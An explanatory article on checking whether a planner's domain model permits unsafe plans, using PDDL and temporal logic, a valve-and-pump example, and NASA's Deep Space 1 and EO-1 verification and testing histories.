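# Checking whether an agent's world model permits unsafe plans before deployment

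## What it means for a world model to permit an unsafe plan

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with choosing actions in advance. A planning program takes a description of part of the world, a starting situation and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that leads from one to the other. Such programs have scheduled the work of spacecraft, including NASA's Deep Space 1 with its Remote Agent software, and are also used in logistics and in search and rescue. Agents built on language models do something similar when they choose from a list of software tools, relying only on written specifications for what each tool does.

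The planning program's only information about the world is the description. If the description permits an action when that action is dangerous, even a program without bugs can return a dangerous plan. Engineers can look for such gaps in the description before deployment.

### The parts of a planning system

When a planning system does something dangerous, the fault may lie in any of several components. The *domain model* is the description of facts, actions, resources and constraints that the planner searches. The *initial state* is the set of facts that hold at the start, and the *goal* is the condition that should hold at the end. The *planner* is the search program, and its output, the *plan*, is a sequence of actions. *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties* (Shrinah and Eder, 2018) adds an executive, which carries out the plan, and a monitor.

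For a waterworks, the domain model contains what is always true of the valves and pumps, such as the rule that an operator can close a valve only if it is open. The initial state contains this morning's readings. A stuck sensor makes the initial state wrong but doesn't affect the domain model. A missing rule about when a valve may close is a fault in the domain model, so it remains when the readings and goal change.

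### An action schema in PDDL

The common language for domain models is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which a committee under Drew McDermott of Yale wrote for a planning competition in 1998. A domain file holds the domain model. A separate problem file holds the objects, the initial state and the goal, so one domain file can serve any number of problems. Actions appear in the domain file as *action schemas*, general descriptions with blanks for the objects involved. Here is one for closing a valve:

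```
(:action close-valve
  :parameters (?v - valve ?p - pump)
  :precondition (and (open ?v) (feeds ?p ?v) (not (running ?p)))
  :effect (not (open ?v)))
```

The names that begin with a question mark are parameters. The *precondition* is what must be true before the action may happen: the valve is open, the pump pushes water through this valve, and the pump is not running. The *effect* is what the action changes, according to the model. Here, the valve is no longer open.

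A modeller's omissions affect which plans a world model permits. Under the rules in *PDDL* (Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, 1998), the language's first manual, an action without a stated precondition can be executed at any time. A fact stays the same unless an effect mentions it, and a fact missing from the initial state normally counts as false. A forgotten precondition therefore causes no error message and makes more plans possible.

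Many planners *ground* the model before they search. They replace each schema's parameters with particular objects, in every combination the types permit, to get a finite set of actions. Fox and Long (2011), in *PDDL2.1*, give a schema for driving a vehicle, with parameters for the vehicle, the two places, and the fuel level before and after. Their sample problem has two vehicles, four cities and three fuel levels, so the schema grounds to 2 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 288 actions. Only four of these can ever happen, because each vehicle has few permitted routes and no action refuels. The car starts in Paris with a full tank and can drive to Berlin and then to Rome. The truck starts in Rome with half a tank and can make one drive, to Paris or to Berlin. Fox and Long don't allow numbers as parameters, partly because an altitude or a voltage could give infinitely many ground actions.

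Whether a model is found safe can depend on which objects the check includes. The schema above is safe for one valve and one pump. With a second pump on the same pipe, grounding yields two versions of the action for that valve, one per pump. If the first pump is off and the second is running, the version that names the first pump has a true precondition, so the model permits closing the valve while the second pump runs. A precondition that covers every pump feeding the valve would fix this, and PDDL can express it, but a check with only one pump would not have revealed the problem. According to Shrinah and Eder, every method that existed as of 2018 had this limit because it needed a grounded model and a specific initial state, while the ungrounded schemas describe infinitely many problems.

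### Stating the question formally

Let D be the domain model, s₀ the initial state and g the goal. A sequence of allowed actions ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩ produces a sequence of states ⟨s₀, s₁, …, sₙ⟩, where each action aᵢ turns state sᵢ₋₁ into sᵢ. The actions form a plan for g if sₙ satisfies g. A *safety property* p is a statement that something bad never happens in any allowed sequence of states. The question is whether D allows a sequence of states that starts from s₀ and violates p. If it does, the actions that produce that sequence are a *counterexample*.

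This definition does not depend on the goal. Shrinah and Eder argue that it should, and would count only sequences that also reach g, whereas most earlier work left the goal open. Either way, reaching the goal and staying safe are different conditions. *SLoSa* (2026), which trains a compact language model to plan for robots, defines a plan as achieving its goal if the final state satisfies the goal, and as safe if the whole trajectory satisfies the safety constraints.

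Linear temporal logic is the usual notation for properties of whole trajectories. It adds to ordinary logic a few operators that range over a sequence of states. G φ ("always") is true if φ holds in every state of the sequence. F φ ("eventually") is true if φ holds in at least one. φ U ψ ("until") is true if ψ holds in some state and φ holds in every state before it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) takes U as basic and defines F φ as "true U φ" and G φ as ¬F ¬φ, meaning that φ fails in no state. It interprets the formulas over finite sequences because a plan is finite.

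For the waterworks, "the pump never runs against a closed valve" becomes G ¬(running ∧ ¬open). The formula F running means that the pump runs at some point. The formula ¬running U open means that the pump stays off until the valve opens. Because U also requires the valve to open eventually, a plan that does nothing violates this formula even though it is harmless.

PDDL did not have an "always" operator at first. The 1998 manual by Ghallab and colleagues included a field for safety constraints, but required only that none be false at the end of the plan. A plan that opened the valve, started the pump, closed the valve and then stopped the pump would have passed, even though the pump ran while the valve was closed. *PDDL papers*, the ICAPS planning conference's list of PDDL versions, shows that the 2000 competition dropped safety constraints along with other features that no competition had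 used, and that later versions built on the reduced language. *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2006) introduced constraints on the whole sequence of states, with operators `always` and `sometime` that correspond to G and F.

### A valve and a pump

A simplified waterworks has one valve, open or closed, and one pump, on or off. At the start, the valve is closed and the pump is off. As above, the pump must never run against a closed valve. "Open" requires a closed valve, "Start" requires an open valve and a pump that is off, and "Stop" requires a running pump. The engineers intended "Close" to require an open valve and a pump that is off, but in this example the modeller forgets the condition on the pump.

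A *model checker* is a program that searches a model's reachable states for a violation of a stated property. The simplest kind starts with a list containing only s₀. It repeatedly takes an unexplored state from the list, tests the property there, applies every ground action whose precondition holds, and adds any new states to the list. If it finds a violation, it traces the steps back to s₀ and reports them as a counterexample. If it runs out of unexplored states without finding one, the property holds for allowed sequences of every length, because longer sequences can only revisit the same states.

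| State | Allowed actions without "pump off" | Allowed actions with "pump off" |
|---|---|---|
| Valve closed, pump off (start) | open | open |
| Valve open, pump off | close, start | close, start |
| Valve open, pump on | close, stop | stop |
| Valve closed, pump on (unsafe) | open, stop | out of reach |

Without the precondition on "close", the checker goes from the starting state to an open valve, then to a running pump, and then, by "close", to the unsafe state. All four states are reachable, and the counterexample is "open", "start", "close". With the precondition, "stop" is the only action available while the pump runs, so the search ends after three states and the property holds.

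Checking properties with F or U requires more than testing single states. In the standard method, which Dantas and colleagues describe, the checker translates the negation of the property into an automaton, runs the automaton in step with the model, and looks for a run that the automaton accepts, which would be a counterexample to the property.

The alternative is testing, in which engineers generate many plans and inspect each one. Cesta, Finzi and colleagues (2010) explain in *Validation and verification issues in a timeline-based planning system* that tests that find no errors leave open whether one exists elsewhere, while a completed search of every reachable state that finds no violation of a property rules out any in the model.

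A pass can be worthless if the model contains an error. Suppose the modeller had mistyped the precondition of "start" so that no state could satisfy it. The checker would then find two reachable states, both with the pump off, and the requirement would hold because the pump never runs. This is a *vacuous result*, a property that holds only because the situation it concerns never arises in the model. Checking whether any state with a running pump is reachable would reveal the problem.

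### Three separate questions

Suppose the real valve has a spring, missing from the model, that pushes it shut when the power dips. The pump has its own power supply and keeps running. The model hasn't changed, so the checker again finds three states and reports that the requirement holds. But at the plant, the first dip while the pump is on leaves it running with the valve shut, which is the state the check had ruled out.

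No search of the model could have found this, because every state that the checker visits comes from the model. Basic PDDL also makes this easy to omit. In PDDL2.1, nothing changes unless the planning agent causes it, which Fox and Long (2011) describe as a limitation in *Modelling Mixed Discrete-Continuous Domains for Planning*. The next version, PDDL2.2, could represent outside changes only at times known in advance, which does not help with a power dip. Fox and Long's extension, PDDL+, adds *events*, which fire when the world meets their preconditions, and *processes*, which change quantities continuously. The definition of a PDDL+ domain used in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) therefore lists event and process symbols alongside the action symbols.

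In PDDL+, the modeller could write an event that shuts the valve when the voltage falls below a threshold. If the model also lets the voltage fall while the pump is running, the unsafe state becomes reachable again, through a plan with only two actions, open and start. The plan would look safe to a reader because PDDL+ plans do not list events. A precondition on "close" can no longer help, since the event shuts the valve without that action. Unless the pump is never started, the fix has to be in the equipment, such as a switch that stops the pump when the voltage falls below the same threshold.

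The spring shows that a check can succeed on one question and leave another untouched. There are three to keep apart:

1. Does the model meet the requirement? A *requirement check* tests whether the model rules out every plan that breaks a stated requirement. The model checker did this, and did it correctly.
2. Does the model match the world? A *fidelity check* tests whether the preconditions and effects agree with the real system. Someone has to compare the model with the valve, or with records of how the valve has behaved.
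3. Does the requirement say what people meant? The formula for the waterworks mentions one valve. If a second valve further down the pipe is shut, the pump pushes against a blocked line and the formula is still true.

Engineers usually use two terms, verification and validation, for these three questions. Cesta and colleagues follow the convention in which verification tests whether a system meets its specified requirements, and validation tests whether models accurately represent the knowledge and objectives of the human experts behind them. Validation in this sense covers both what the experts believe about the plant and what they want from it. But an expert who does not know about the spring will approve a model that omits it, and that model will accurately represent the expert's knowledge.

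The third question is also awkward because, as Dantas and colleagues point out, there is usually nothing in a new domain to compare a formal specification with except the specification itself. To certify that the formula correctly renders the English, a program would already need a correct formal version of the English. People can still read the formula, or look at sequences it permits and say whether they would accept them. They might then catch a problem like the end-of-plan reading of safety constraints in the 1998 manual, which lets a plan violate a constraint partway through if the constraint holds at the end. Most people who write that a pump must never run against a closed valve mean to rule out even brief violations.

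The repaired precondition falls between the first two questions. An operator can physically close a valve on a running pump, so "pump off" is an operating rule that the modeller has written as a fact about valves. Gerevini and Long describe another place for such rules in PDDL3, where a domain file can include constraints that every valid plan must respect but that are not physical limitations, such as legal constraints and operating procedures. The action schemas can then describe what the equipment can do, but the planner has more work because it must support constraints over whole trajectories.

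### Why check the model apart from the planner

A planner is *sound* if it returns only plans that the model allows and that end in the goal. It is *complete* if it finds a plan whenever one exists. Of the two, only soundness matters for safety. If no sequence the model allows from that initial state violates the requirement, then a sound planner starting there cannot return a plan that violates it in the model, whatever its search method or goal. An incomplete planner may miss good plans, but the guarantee still holds.

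A model may allow an unsafe sequence that a given planner would never choose. If the goal is a running pump, any sensible planner stops after "open" and "start", so the missing precondition on "close" does no harm. But relying on this would be a mistake, because missing preconditions create shortcuts and many planners search for short plans. If the valve starts open with the pump running, and the goal is a closed valve, the correct model requires two actions, "stop" and then "close". The faulty model requires only "close", so a planner that minimises the number of actions will always choose the unsafe plan.

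Soundness is also comparatively easy to check. A separate validator can replay each plan the planner returns against the model. Cesta and colleagues note that one such tool, VAL, has been used in the international planning competitions since 2002. A validator doesn't help when the model is wrong, because it checks the plan against the same incorrect preconditions that the planner used.

Practitioners have another reason for concentrating on the model. In the preface to the 2005 *Workshop on Verification and Validation of Model-Based Planning and Scheduling Systems*, Fox, Goldberg and colleagues (2005) observe that the planning engine stays largely the same from one application to the next, while the domain model is specific to each. They report that most errors are in domain models, which can be inconsistent, incomplete or inaccurate, but they base this on experience and give no counts. Later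 papers, including those of Cesta and colleagues and of Shrinah and Eder, repeat the same three adjectives, so their agreement adds little. The argument from reuse is stronger. Every application exercises the same engine, so a bug missed in one may well show up in the next, but a new domain model has not been tested by earlier use.

### What the search costs

Two yes-or-no facts gave four states. With n such facts there can be up to 2ⁿ states, so twenty valves and twenty pumps, at one fact each, allow up to about 1.1 trillion. The number of facts also grows quickly, because a relation between two objects, such as which pump feeds which valve, adds one fact for every pair. The reachable states may be far fewer than the maximum, as they were with the correct valve model (three of four), but nobody knows how many there are without searching them. Cesta and colleagues concluded in 2010 that model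 checking could typically handle only domains of moderate size.

Checking whether an unsafe state is reachable is the same problem as deciding whether a plan exists with that state as its goal. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that this problem is PSPACE-complete for grounded models with simple facts and deterministic actions. PSPACE is the class of problems that can be solved with memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input, however long the computation takes. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and computer scientists generally assume, without proof, that they are harder than NP-complete problems.

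The proof that planning belongs to the class uses a procedure that needs little memory but can take a very long time. A shortest plan may have exponentially many steps, too many to write down, so Bylander's procedure never writes it out. To find out whether state B is within N steps of state A, it tries each possible state as a midpoint and tests whether the midpoint is within N/2 steps of A and B is within N/2 steps of the midpoint. It splits those halves in the same way. It stores only one midpoint per level at a time, and there are about log₂ N levels. With forty facts, that comes to roughly forty midpoints of forty bits each, or about 1,600 bits, but the number of midpoints to try is astronomical. For the other half of the result, Bylander showed that planning actions can imitate the individual steps of any computation that fits in polynomial memory.

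Planning remains PSPACE-complete even when no action has more than two preconditions and two effects, a limit that every action in the one-valve, one-pump example meets. Bylander found some easy cases, such as models whose actions have no preconditions, but that case does not help when the safety rules are preconditions. PSPACE-completeness describes the worst case, however, and a particular model with thousands of facts may be quick to search.

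More faithful models tend to be harder to search. A model with continuous quantities, such as a falling voltage, no longer has a finite set of states to list. Fox and Long show that whether a PDDL+ plan exists is decidable under certain restrictions on the model. Without such restrictions, there may be no procedure that is guaranteed to finish with an answer. To get that guarantee, a modeller can replace the voltage with a yes-or-no fact, "power normal", and an action that can make it false at any moment. The model is then finite again and includes the spring, but it treats every dip as equally possible at every instant, including some that the real power supply could never produce.

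## Deep Space 1: testing and model checking the Remote Agent planner's model

NASA launched Deep Space 1 in October 1998 to test twelve new technologies in flight. One was the Remote Agent, software that planned the spacecraft's work and carried it out without step-by-step commands from the ground. In May 1999 it became the first artificially intelligent agent to control a NASA spacecraft. The engineers who tested its planner published detailed figures on their tests and results, and other NASA researchers tried to replace some of that testing with model checking.

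### The Remote Agent and its planner

The Remote Agent received goals, such as thrusting with the ion engine for at most 12 hours, instead of the usual list of commands with a time for each. As Bernard, Gamble and colleagues explain in *Remote Agent Experiment*, the technical report on the flight, the planner turned these goals into a plan. An *executive* broke each step of the plan into commands and sent them to the spacecraft's other software. A diagnosis program compared sensor readings with those its own model predicted, and suggested repairs when they differed. If the repairs failed, the executive abandoned the plan, put the spacecraft into a safe standby state and requested a new plan. Nobody on the ground could correct a plan before the executive began to carry it out.

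The planner was HSTS, the Heuristic Scheduling Testbed System, which has its own modelling language. An HSTS model describes what happens over stretches of time, whereas basic PDDL describes steps from one state to the next. The model has a *timeline* for each thing that can vary, such as the direction in which the spacecraft points or the state of the engine. A *token* is an interval during which a timeline keeps one value. Tokens represent both actions and states, such as "thrusting" and "standby" on the engine's timeline.

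Constraints between tokens, called *compatibilities*, serve the same purpose as preconditions in PDDL. In an example from Bernard and colleagues, a thrusting token must start exactly when one standby token ends and end exactly when another starts. It uses 2,416 watts and must lie within a token for constant pointing in the right direction, which must itself follow a completed turn towards the target. Given the goal of thrusting, the planner adds tokens for standby, pointing and turning until every compatibility holds, and backtracks when it cannot satisfy one. If the modeller had left out the compatibility on pointing, the model would have permitted plans in which the engine thrusts during a turn.

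The flight model was small by the standards of ordinary software. The figures Bernard and colleagues list for each subsystem add up to 18 timelines, 33 kinds of value and 48 compatibilities. But some information the planner needed was outside the model. For instance, the planner queried the attitude-control software during its search to get the length of a turn.

### Choosing the test cases

A planner can fail by returning an incorrect plan or by finding no plan within the time limit. In *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner*, Smith, Feather and Muscettola (2000) call the second a failure to converge. They would have preferred to prove that the model ruled out incorrect plans, but thought the problem was almost certainly undecidable in general, meaning no procedure could settle every case. So they ran the planner on a sample of inputs and examined the plans.

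The testers described each input with 20 parameters, including the plan's starting time, whether the camera was on, where the spacecraft was pointing and how long its turns took. For parameters with many possible values, they picked a few, either values where they expected trouble or a high, a middle and a low value. These choices still allow about 30 billion combinations, although the mission's rules exclude some of them.

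*All-pairs* selection reduces this number drastically. It requires only that, for any two parameters, every combination of their chosen values appears in at least one test. Three on-off switches have eight possible settings, but four tests cover all the pairs: one with every switch off, and the three with exactly two switches on. For k parameters with v values each, the number of tests is proportional to (v/2) log₂ k, so doubling the number of parameters adds only a fixed number of tests.

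An all-pairs test differs from any familiar input in many ways at once, so when the planner found no plan, the testers could not easily see why. They added an *all-values* set, made up of an input known to give a valid plan and variants that each changed one parameter. This takes 1 + Σ(vᵢ − 1) tests, where vᵢ is the number of values of parameter i. If a variant failed, the changed value was responsible. When an all-pairs test failed, the testers first assumed that the failure had the same cause as that of any failed all-values test that shared a value with it. They investigated further only if the all-pairs test still failed after they repaired that cause.

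Smith and colleagues report 289 cases, but their breakdown adds up to 267 (126 all-pairs cases, 119 all-values cases and 22 for the planner's interfaces). The difference is 22, so they may have counted the interface cases twice. Bernard and colleagues give 269.

A full round of testing took 5.6 work-weeks, of which running the cases took only 0.1. The testers spent 3.0 weeks updating and debugging the cases and tools, 1.5 reviewing results, and 1.0 filing and closing bug reports. Much of the updating was needed because the model was still changing. When a developer added a parameter to a kind of token, input files containing such tokens had to change too, and the testers did not always hear about the change. A case with an outdated input could then fail when the planner was fine, or pass when it should have failed.

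### A second specification

With hundreds of plans to examine, the testers needed a *test oracle*, a program that decides whether an output is correct. Checking for convergence was easy, since the planner either returned a plan in time or didn't. To check correctness, the oracle needed something to compare the plan with. The model was available, but Smith and colleagues saw "little point in validating the model against itself".

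One of the model's rules was that the camera must not take pictures while the engine thrusts. If the modeller had forgotten this rule, a plan that scheduled both at once would have satisfied every compatibility in the model and passed. Similarly, an unsafe plan from the faulty valve model would pass a validator that used the same model.

The team therefore wrote a small, separate set of requirements in first-order predicate logic, which can express statements about every token or about the existence of one. The rule about the camera could look like this:

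∀i ∀t (picture(i) ∧ thrust(t) → end(i) ≤ start(t) ∨ end(t) ≤ start(i))

In words, for every picture-taking token i and every thrusting token t, one ends before the other starts. The oracle loaded each plan into a database as a list of facts and checked the formulas against those facts. If the model lacked the rule, a plan with overlapping picture-taking and thrusting tokens would now fail the check. Spacecraft engineers had reviewed the requirements in English, since few of them could be expected to review the formulas.

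The oracle also automatically converted each compatibility, a constraint in the model, into a formula of the form "if token A is in the plan, there is a token B that stands in the temporal relation R to A". Testing plans against these formulas showed whether the search program was enforcing the model's constraints.

Smith and colleagues did not think the method foolproof. The list of requirements could be incomplete, or the English that the engineers approved could differ from the logic that the program tested. Because the planning team wrote the requirements, a rule the team didn't know about could also be missing from both the requirements and the model, and only the engineers' review might have caught it.

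### What the tests found

Smith and colleagues sorted the bugs by type and by the tests that exposed them. The last column covers bugs found by the interface tests and bugs that people came across during development.

| Type of bug | Found by all-values tests | Added by all-pairs tests | Found in other ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence | 20 | 12 | 1 |
| Correctness | 37 | 5 | 9 |
| Interface | 25 | 3 | 24 |
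| Engine | 22 | 5 | 30 |
| Total | 104 | 25 | 64 |

The two systematic sets found 88% of the known convergence and correctness bugs, but only about half of the rest. Changing one value at a time exposed most of the convergence and correctness bugs. Changing pairs of values added 12 convergence bugs to the 20 already found, but only 5 correctness bugs to 37. Smith and colleagues suggest that the planner often runs out of time because several constraints interact, while a single value can expose a wrong plan. They also expect that testing every combination of three values would add still fewer bugs than pairs did, but this extrapolates from two points. The 88% also excludes any bugs that nobody found. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they had no objective measure of the planner's reliability.

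The records from Deep Space 1 also allow a numerical check of the common opinion that faults lie mostly in domain models. Bernard and colleagues attributed about 45% of the 233 problem reports on the planner to the model and fewer than 10% to the search engine. The rest included file formats, requests and reminders. But Smith and colleagues classed 57 of their 193 bugs, or about 30%, as engine bugs, so the two teams must have classified faults differently. The model had far more faults than the engine on the first count, though I would not rely on the exact ratio.

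One bug escaped both sets, and the team found it by luck while integrating the software. It depended on the combination of the time the ion engine took to start, the time left before the next window for navigation pictures, and the length of the turn from the thrusting direction to the first asteroid. All-pairs selection doesn't guarantee that a given combination of three values will be tested. With three parameters of three values each, nine tests can cover every pair, but there are 27 combinations, so a bug that needs exactly one of them has a one-in-three chance of showing up.

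Continuous quantities make this worse. Suppose a problem appears when the start-up time plus the turn time just exceeds the time left. The critical cases are then those where the two sides are nearly equal, and a tester who picks high, middle and low values for each quantity may miss them all. Smith and colleagues point out that an equation relating the three quantities would have identified the values to test. But writing that equation requires looking inside the model, and the all-pairs method treats the planner as a black box.

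### A new mission profile and 88 more cases

The testers had concentrated on variations of two mission profiles, or sets of goals, one lasting 12 hours and the other six days. In March 1999 the Deep Space 1 project ruled out the six-day profile. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues (1999), in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, explain that the project was worried about the thermal effects of switching off the camera, and wanted only about 12 hours of thrust so that the spacecraft would stay on course for an asteroid. The team compressed the profile to two days.

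In the six-day profile, gaps between activities had let the planner fit in extra steps without undoing earlier choices. The shorter profile lacked those gaps, and the planner backtracked so much that it ran out of time. The tests had also assumed that turns took at most 20 minutes, when real turns could take over an hour. Combining the test values more carefully could not have corrected the mistaken range of turn times.

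Smith and colleagues write that the new profile exposed no new bugs, but later say that it caused new convergence failures. Perhaps they did not count a slow search as a bug. Nayak and colleagues count 22 change requests for the planner in 1999 that arose outside the formal tests, most of them because it worked correctly but too slowly. Slow planning could prevent the mission from achieving its goals, but the spacecraft could wait safely in standby, whereas an incorrect plan could have led to harmful commands.

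There was no time to rebuild the test suite, so the team concentrated on when a fault might force the planner to make a new plan. A new plan could start at any of the 172,800 seconds in the two days. Using their knowledge of the model, the engineers identified by hand 25 start times at which the plan's structure would change. They then ran 88 cases at, near and between those times, and found two more bugs. Their analysis showed that the planner would find no plan for about 0.5% of start times, or about 14 minutes of the 48 hours, and they prepared procedures in case that happened.

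These 88 cases could represent so many others because plans between two neighbouring boundaries have the same structure and differ only in their timing. This holds only if the engineers found all the boundaries. Smith and colleagues wanted to replace this judgement with a formal measure of coverage, but knew of none for planning models. They proposed, among other things, recording which of the model's constraints a set of plans had exercised, and with which values. PDVer, a later tool for testing PDDL models, derives its tests from logical formulas that each describe a case to cover.

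### Model checking without time

Even a good sample leaves most plans unexamined. Before the flight, John Penix, Charles Pecheur and Klaus Havelund of NASA's Ames Research Center had tried an exhaustive search, which they reported in *Using Model Checking to Validate AI Planner Domain Models* (1998). Pecheur describes the experiment in *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA*. The researchers translated a small model of an autonomous robot by hand from the planner's language for three model checkers (Spin, Murphi and SMV) and found several flaws that testing had missed.

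SMV finished in 0.05 seconds, while Spin and Murphi took about 30 seconds. Spin and Murphi visit states one at a time. SMV is a *symbolic* model checker, which represents a whole set of states by a logical condition they share. In a system with 40 yes-or-no facts, the condition "the camera is off" covers about 550 billion states. SMV can compute the condition for all states one step away without listing any of them. This suits planning models, which typically constrain the next step only loosely and so allow many states at any time. On other problems, the conditions can become so large that SMV loses its advantage.

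All three translations recorded the order of events but not their duration, and had no continuous parameters. This was a serious omission for a spacecraft. Without durations, the translations could not have represented the bug that the all-pairs tests missed, which was about whether activities fitted into the time available.

### Timed automata and the rover

In *Verification of plan models using UPPAAL*, Khatib, Muscettola and Havelund add time back to the analysis. UPPAAL is a model checker for *timed automata*, which are diagrams of nodes and arrows with clocks attached. All clocks advance at the same rate, and taking an arrow can reset a clock to zero. An *invariant* on a node limits how long the system can stay there, and a *guard* on an arrow prevents the system from taking it too early. Automata can also share a channel, which forces the system to take an arrow in one at the same moment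 as an arrow in another.

A clock can have infinitely many readings, so UPPAAL cannot list them. It stores limits on the clocks and on the differences between them, and treats all readings within those limits as one symbolic state.

Khatib and colleagues illustrate their translation with a rover that leaves its spacecraft to collect a rock. The model has two timelines. The rock is either at its original location or with the rover. The rover's timeline has four values:

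| Rover's activity | Duration | What comes before | What comes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the spacecraft | 0 to 10 | Returning | Going to the rock |
| Going to the rock | 5 to 20 | At the spacecraft, or getting the rock | Getting the rock |
| Getting the rock | 3 to 9 | Going to the rock | Returning, or going to the rock |
| Returning | No limit given | Getting the rock | At the spacecraft |

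The rock must also pass to the rover at the moment the rover finishes getting it. If the rover starts at the spacecraft and the goal is to have the rock, HSTS returns a plan in which the rover waits, goes to the rock, gets it and starts back. The rover can have the rock after 8 time units at the earliest (0 + 5 + 3) and 39 at the latest (10 + 20 + 9).

The translation gives each timeline an automaton with its own clock, and each value a node. "Getting the rock" becomes a node with the invariant c₁ ≤ 9, where c₁ is the rover's clock, and its outgoing arrows have the guard c₁ ≥ 3. The rover stays in the node for 3 to 9 time units, and the arrow it leaves by resets the clock for the next activity. The rule about what comes next becomes two alternative arrows. A channel links both to the rock's only arrow, which goes from its original location to the rover, so the rover cannot finish getting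 the rock unless the rock makes that move.

The model checker can then search for a run that reaches a planning goal. Khatib and colleagues used UPPAAL to check whether any run reaches a state in which the rock is with the rover. It found one with the same steps as the HSTS plan. To check safety, an engineer searches for a run that reaches a state that should never occur. Khatib and colleagues recommend testing that values that should exclude each other never hold together, because a violation can reveal a missing compatibility. They also recommend testing whether each value is reachable, which would catch vacuous results.

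In their small example, a rover that already has the rock should not set off to fetch it, but the model allows "going to the rock" straight after "getting the rock". That rule was meant for picking up another rock, and the model has only one. A search for a state in which the rover is going to the rock while carrying it would return a counterexample: wait, go, get, go. If the run continues, the rover reaches "getting the rock" again and is stuck there, because the rock has no second arrow to match the rover's. As with the faulty valve model, a planner with a simple goal, here obtaining the rock, would stop before this point.

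The translation was not applied to the flight model. Khatib and colleagues write that it works well for "models of limited size and complexity", but that complete planning models are much too complex for it and would first have to be simplified. It also covered only part of the HSTS language. Turns would have been hard to translate too, because their duration was supplied by other software and depended on when they started, while guards and invariants compare clocks with fixed numbers. An engineer could have substituted a range of durations that included every possible turn. If that range had stopped at 20 minutes, as it did in the tests, UPPAAL would have exhaustively searched a model that wrongly left out longer turns.

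Models without clocks were easier to check. Pecheur reports that NASA and Carnegie Mellon University built a tool that automatically translated the models used by Livingstone, the Remote Agent's diagnosis program, into SMV. Engineers at Kennedy Space Center used it on a model of a plant for making rocket propellant on Mars, and SMV could process that model in under a minute. Livingstone's models reduce sensor readings to values such as "high" and "low", and every state of the propellant plant was at most three steps from the start. The problem remained open for planners, and a later project on ASPEN, the Earth Observing-1 satellite's planner, again had to find a way to search a spacecraft model for undesirable plans.

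NASA approved the Deep Space 1 planning model for flight based on the tests, without a proof that it was safe. As a safeguard, a single command from the ground or from the spacecraft's own fault protection could shut the Remote Agent down.

### The deadlock in flight

The Remote Agent took control on the morning of 17 May 1999. Its planner produced a correct first plan, although it searched in a different order than it had in the ground rehearsal because the spacecraft had a different file of asteroid targets. At about seven the next morning, Pacific time, engineers noticed that the Remote Agent had not ordered the ion engine to stop thrusting. The spacecraft was healthy, but the plan was no longer advancing. The engineers gathered what information they could and stopped the experiment, with about 70% of its objectives complete.

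By late that afternoon they had found the cause. Nayak and colleagues and Bernard and colleagues both place it in the plan-execution code, where two *threads* (parts of a program that run side by side) were in *deadlock*, each waiting for a signal from the other. In *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, Havelund, Lowry and colleagues show how this happened. Before going to sleep, one thread compared a count of incoming events with the count it had last recorded. It kept working if the counts differed and otherwise slept until the next event.

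The thread made the comparison and went to sleep in two separate steps. If an event arrived between them, it was too late to affect the comparison and the thread was not yet asleep to be woken, so the thread went to sleep and missed the event. The other thread was waiting for an event that only the sleeping thread could send, so neither could continue. The programmers should have enclosed the two steps in a *critical section*, a stretch of code that other threads cannot interrupt. The deadlock required such exact timing that it never occurred in more than 300 hours of system-level tests on the ground.

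A check of the planner's model would not have covered any of this. The model described the engine, the camera and the spacecraft's attitude, but not the executive's threads. Its compatibilities required every period of thrusting to end in standby. The executive failed by stopping partway through the plan, and it would have done so even with a perfect model and a perfect planner.

Model checking could find the error when researchers applied it to the faulty code. In 1997, Havelund and colleagues used Spin on another part of the executive and found five errors, one of which followed the same pattern as the in-flight error. Building the model took about 12 person-weeks, and checking it took one. Programmers wrote the code that failed in flight after that study ended. After the failure, the same research group spent a weekend trying to find the bug without help from those who had already diagnosed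 it. Some members read the code to identify suspicious sections, and others modelled those sections in Java and ran the model through Spin, which reported the deadlock.

The Deep Space 1 project decided not to upload a fix because there had been too little time to test it. The Remote Agent ran again on 21 May with a new six-hour scenario and completed its remaining objectives. During that run, a message about the state of the ion engine was lost between the flight software and the Remote Agent, so the agent's estimate of the engine's state was wrong. The error was harmless, but it was another problem that no check of the planning model would have revealed.

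Bernard and colleagues concluded that validating the models was not enough. They had aimed their formal tests at the models and relied on those same tests to exercise the rest of the software. They still considered this reasonable for code that had run unchanged for years with many different models, but parts of the Remote Agent were much newer.

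## Earth Observing-1: searching the plans a spacecraft model allows

NASA's Earth Observing-1 (EO-1), a satellite that photographed the Earth's surface, ran under an onboard planner for more than 12 years between 2003 and 2017 (Reich and Chien, 2025, *Trusted Autonomy on Mars*). By comparison, the Remote Agent controlled Deep Space 1 for about two days in 1999. Like the Deep Space 1 team, the EO-1 team relied on reviews and tests to approve its planning model for flight. But researchers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), the NASA centre that developed the planner, later translated the full-size EO-1 model for a model checker and searched billions of its states.

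### The satellite's planner

EO-1's software compared new images with earlier ones to detect floods, fires and other changes. When it found one, it set a new goal, such as a more detailed image of the same place, and the planner worked out how to get it. The satellite had about eight ten-minute contacts with the ground each day and had to operate without supervision between them.

The planner was CASPER, an onboard version of ASPEN that keeps revising its plan. ASPEN models are written in its own language, AML, and consist mainly of *activities*, which correspond to action schemas in PDDL. An activity can reserve a resource, require a state variable to have a certain value, and change that value when it starts or ends. It can also consist of smaller activities, with rules about their order.

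Havelund, Groce and colleagues explain in *Automated Testing of Planning Models* that ASPEN explores only a small part of the possible plans, because its purpose is to find one good plan quickly. This suits a slow onboard computer, but it limits what engineers can learn from running ASPEN on test cases. ASPEN may find no plan when one exists, and even if every plan it returns is safe, the model may still allow an unsafe plan that the search never reached.

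### How the team validated the agent

*Validating the Autonomous EO-1 Science Agent*, a paper by Cichy, Chien and colleagues from the 2005 workshop on verifying planning systems, describes the work before and during the first flights. The agent had two layers on top of the satellite's original flight software. CASPER planned activities over tens of minutes. A program called SCL expanded each activity into commands and checked them against a second, more detailed model. The flight software then carried out the commands, and could reject dangerous ones or put the satellite into a safe mode. The team knew that the flight software's safeguards were not foolproof and did not want to depend on them.

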